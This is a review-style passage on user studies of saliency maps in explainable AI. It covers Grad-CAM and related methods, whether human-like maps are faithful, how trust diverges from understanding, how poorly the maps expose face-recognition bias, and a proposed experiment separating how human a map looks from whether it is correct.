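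In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) did find a difference between methods. They showed each of 166 graduates in information or communication technology maps from one of three methods and gave them tasks such as estimating the classifier's accuracy. Grad-CAM improved their abilities most, but Guided Backpropagation, whose maps mostly trace edges, had the best mathematical scores. The three groups didn't differ in trust or satisfaction, so neither the scores nor people's opinions showed which maps were most useful.

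A saliency map's similarity to human attention doesn't seem to show whether the map helps users. According to Müller, user study results typically diverge from scores for both faithfulness and similarity to regions that people selected. Finding out whether a map helps its users therefore requires testing it with them.

### When the map has nothing to add

A saliency map can be both human-like and faithful and still be no help. In *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how well 68 people could predict the behaviour of the object detector YOLO-v5s on driving scenes. Participants clicked on the vehicles they thought the detector would find and on anything they thought it would mistake for a vehicle. They also judged whether covering part of a detected vehicle would change the output. They then studied 32 other scenes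 in which coloured boxes marked the detector's hits, misses and false alarms. In one of the two conditions, these scenes also included saliency maps. Everyone then repeated both prediction tasks with new scenes.

After this training, participants were better at predicting false alarms ($p < .001$) and judging the effect of covering part of a vehicle ($p = .009$). Those who had seen saliency maps improved no more than those who hadn't. Neither group got better at predicting which vehicles the detector would miss, which may be the most important thing to know in a self-driving car. The maps could hardly have helped with this, since such methods typically highlight nothing for an object that the detector didn't find.

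Qi, Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants gained nothing from the maps because they already looked at what the detector used. Participants' attention maps during the prediction task explained the detector about as faithfully as the saliency maps did ($p = .960$ for the difference). The two kinds of map also tended to be faithful on the same images, with a correlation of .79. Belief projection is harmless in such a case, because the person and the AI rely on similar evidence.

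The study can't rule out a small benefit, because its sample size was chosen to detect medium-sized effects. It also concerns a detector, whereas for the two image classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested, human attention was less faithful than saliency maps. People can therefore learn more from a classifier's map than from a detector's, and they would lose more information if someone made the map look like what they expect.

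Participants also stopped assuming that the detector's overall performance matched their own, an assumption called belief projection. However, their new estimates were no closer to its actual performance.

### Trust and missed bias

The published version of the study by Liu and colleagues (2024) adds that maps tuned to resemble human gaze increased users' trust in both image classifiers and object detectors. For the classifiers, tuning had also made the maps slightly less faithful to how the AI worked, so greater trust does not show that an explanation is better.

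Other studies also found that people's trust in an AI system does not always match how well they understand it. In *GANterfactual*, a study of explanations for people without medical training, one group saw maps from LIME, which hides segments of an image to find the important ones. Another group saw altered images that showed what would have changed the AI's answer. The LIME group trusted the system about as much as the other group, but understood it significantly less well. *CX-ToM* measured "justified trust", meaning trust that fits what a system can do, and found that Grad-CAM and similar maps did not raise it significantly compared with giving no explanation.

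Well-placed maps can also make people less critical. In one study Müller reviews, such maps led participants to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. In another, people took a map that highlighted informative regions as a sign that the AI was correct. These results fit belief projection, although neither study compared the maps with participants' own drawings.

Of the uses of saliency maps in Müller's review, detecting bias has the most consistent support, but it depends on the kind of bias. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) trained one face-recognition model on a balanced set of synthetic faces. They trained a second on a set where the light-skinned faces appeared only from the front, and a third on a set where the dark-skinned faces did. Forty people then each completed 32 trials comparing pairs of the models' saliency maps.

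Participants chose the fair model in 52.8% of trials, close to chance ($p = .36$), when it was paired with the model that had seen dark-skinned faces only from the front. When it was paired with the model that had seen light-skinned faces only from the front, they chose the biased model in 58.1% of trials ($p = .005$). Their confidence didn't consistently depend on which model was fair.

The second result may be less certain than its p-value suggests, because a binomial test treats all the choices as independent, although each person made several. Either way, the maps didn't reliably expose the bias, probably because this bias has no location in the image. A map can reveal that a model relies on a caption or a watermark by highlighting it, but when the training data has too few side views, the map may still highlight the face, as people expect. Similarly, in one study in Müller's review,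 maps helped people judge a model more realistically when it relied on a spurious correlation, but not when its training labels were wrong.

### The case for human-like maps

One good reason to want saliency maps that look human is that they may be easier to read. In Müller and colleagues' study, participants recognised lighthouses and windmills more easily from fragments selected by other people than from fragments selected by XAI methods, though Grad-CAM's fragments worked as well for indoor scenes. The study measured how well people recognised the images, not how well they understood the AI. Qi and colleagues suggest that RISE maps are easier to understand because they are closer to human attention, but this has not been tested.

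Users may also reject maps that don't match their priorities. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, saliency maps received the lowest average satisfaction score of all the explanations tested. One surgeon objected that they focused on the most obvious anatomical boundaries and less on the neighbouring areas, where surgery is most dangerous. A map that highlighted those areas would be a more useful guide for the surgeon, but it would be a false explanation if the model ignores them. In that case, the surgeon's complaint might be the first sign of a real weakness in the model.

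The strongest practical case is teaching. Müller found that people learning to distinguish similar categories consistently did better on a later test when they had received saliency maps as feedback during training. Whether maps that resemble human attention help more has not been measured. A map teaches a beginner something only if it marks features she would have overlooked, so it should probably resemble an expert's attention more than her own. The higher ratings for explorative explainers' texts don't show whether resemblance helps, because they are ratings of written descriptions.

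Designers might be able to keep some of the gain in readability without the false reassurance. They can give a saliency map the smoothness of a human heatmap and still leave it bright on the pasture if the classifier used the pasture. Moving the brightness onto the horse would hide the classifier's reliance on the pasture, which the viewer needs to know about. Qi, Zhang and colleagues go further and propose XAI that estimates what a user believes about the AI and adapts its explanations to bring those beliefs closer to how the AI works. Such a system would emphasise where the model differs from the user's expectations, but it is so far only a proposal.

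An experiment could separate the effect of a map looking human from the effect of it being right. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) provides a useful design. Participants predict how a simulated AI will classify graphs of data over time, and different groups see heatmaps that overlap by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the region that determines the answer. Researchers could adapt this design to photographs, vary the overlap and the map's similarity to human attention independently, and measure both trust and the accuracy of people's predictions. If human-like maps raised trust equally whether they were right or wrong, but improved predictions only when they were right, users' trust would be a poor reason to choose them.
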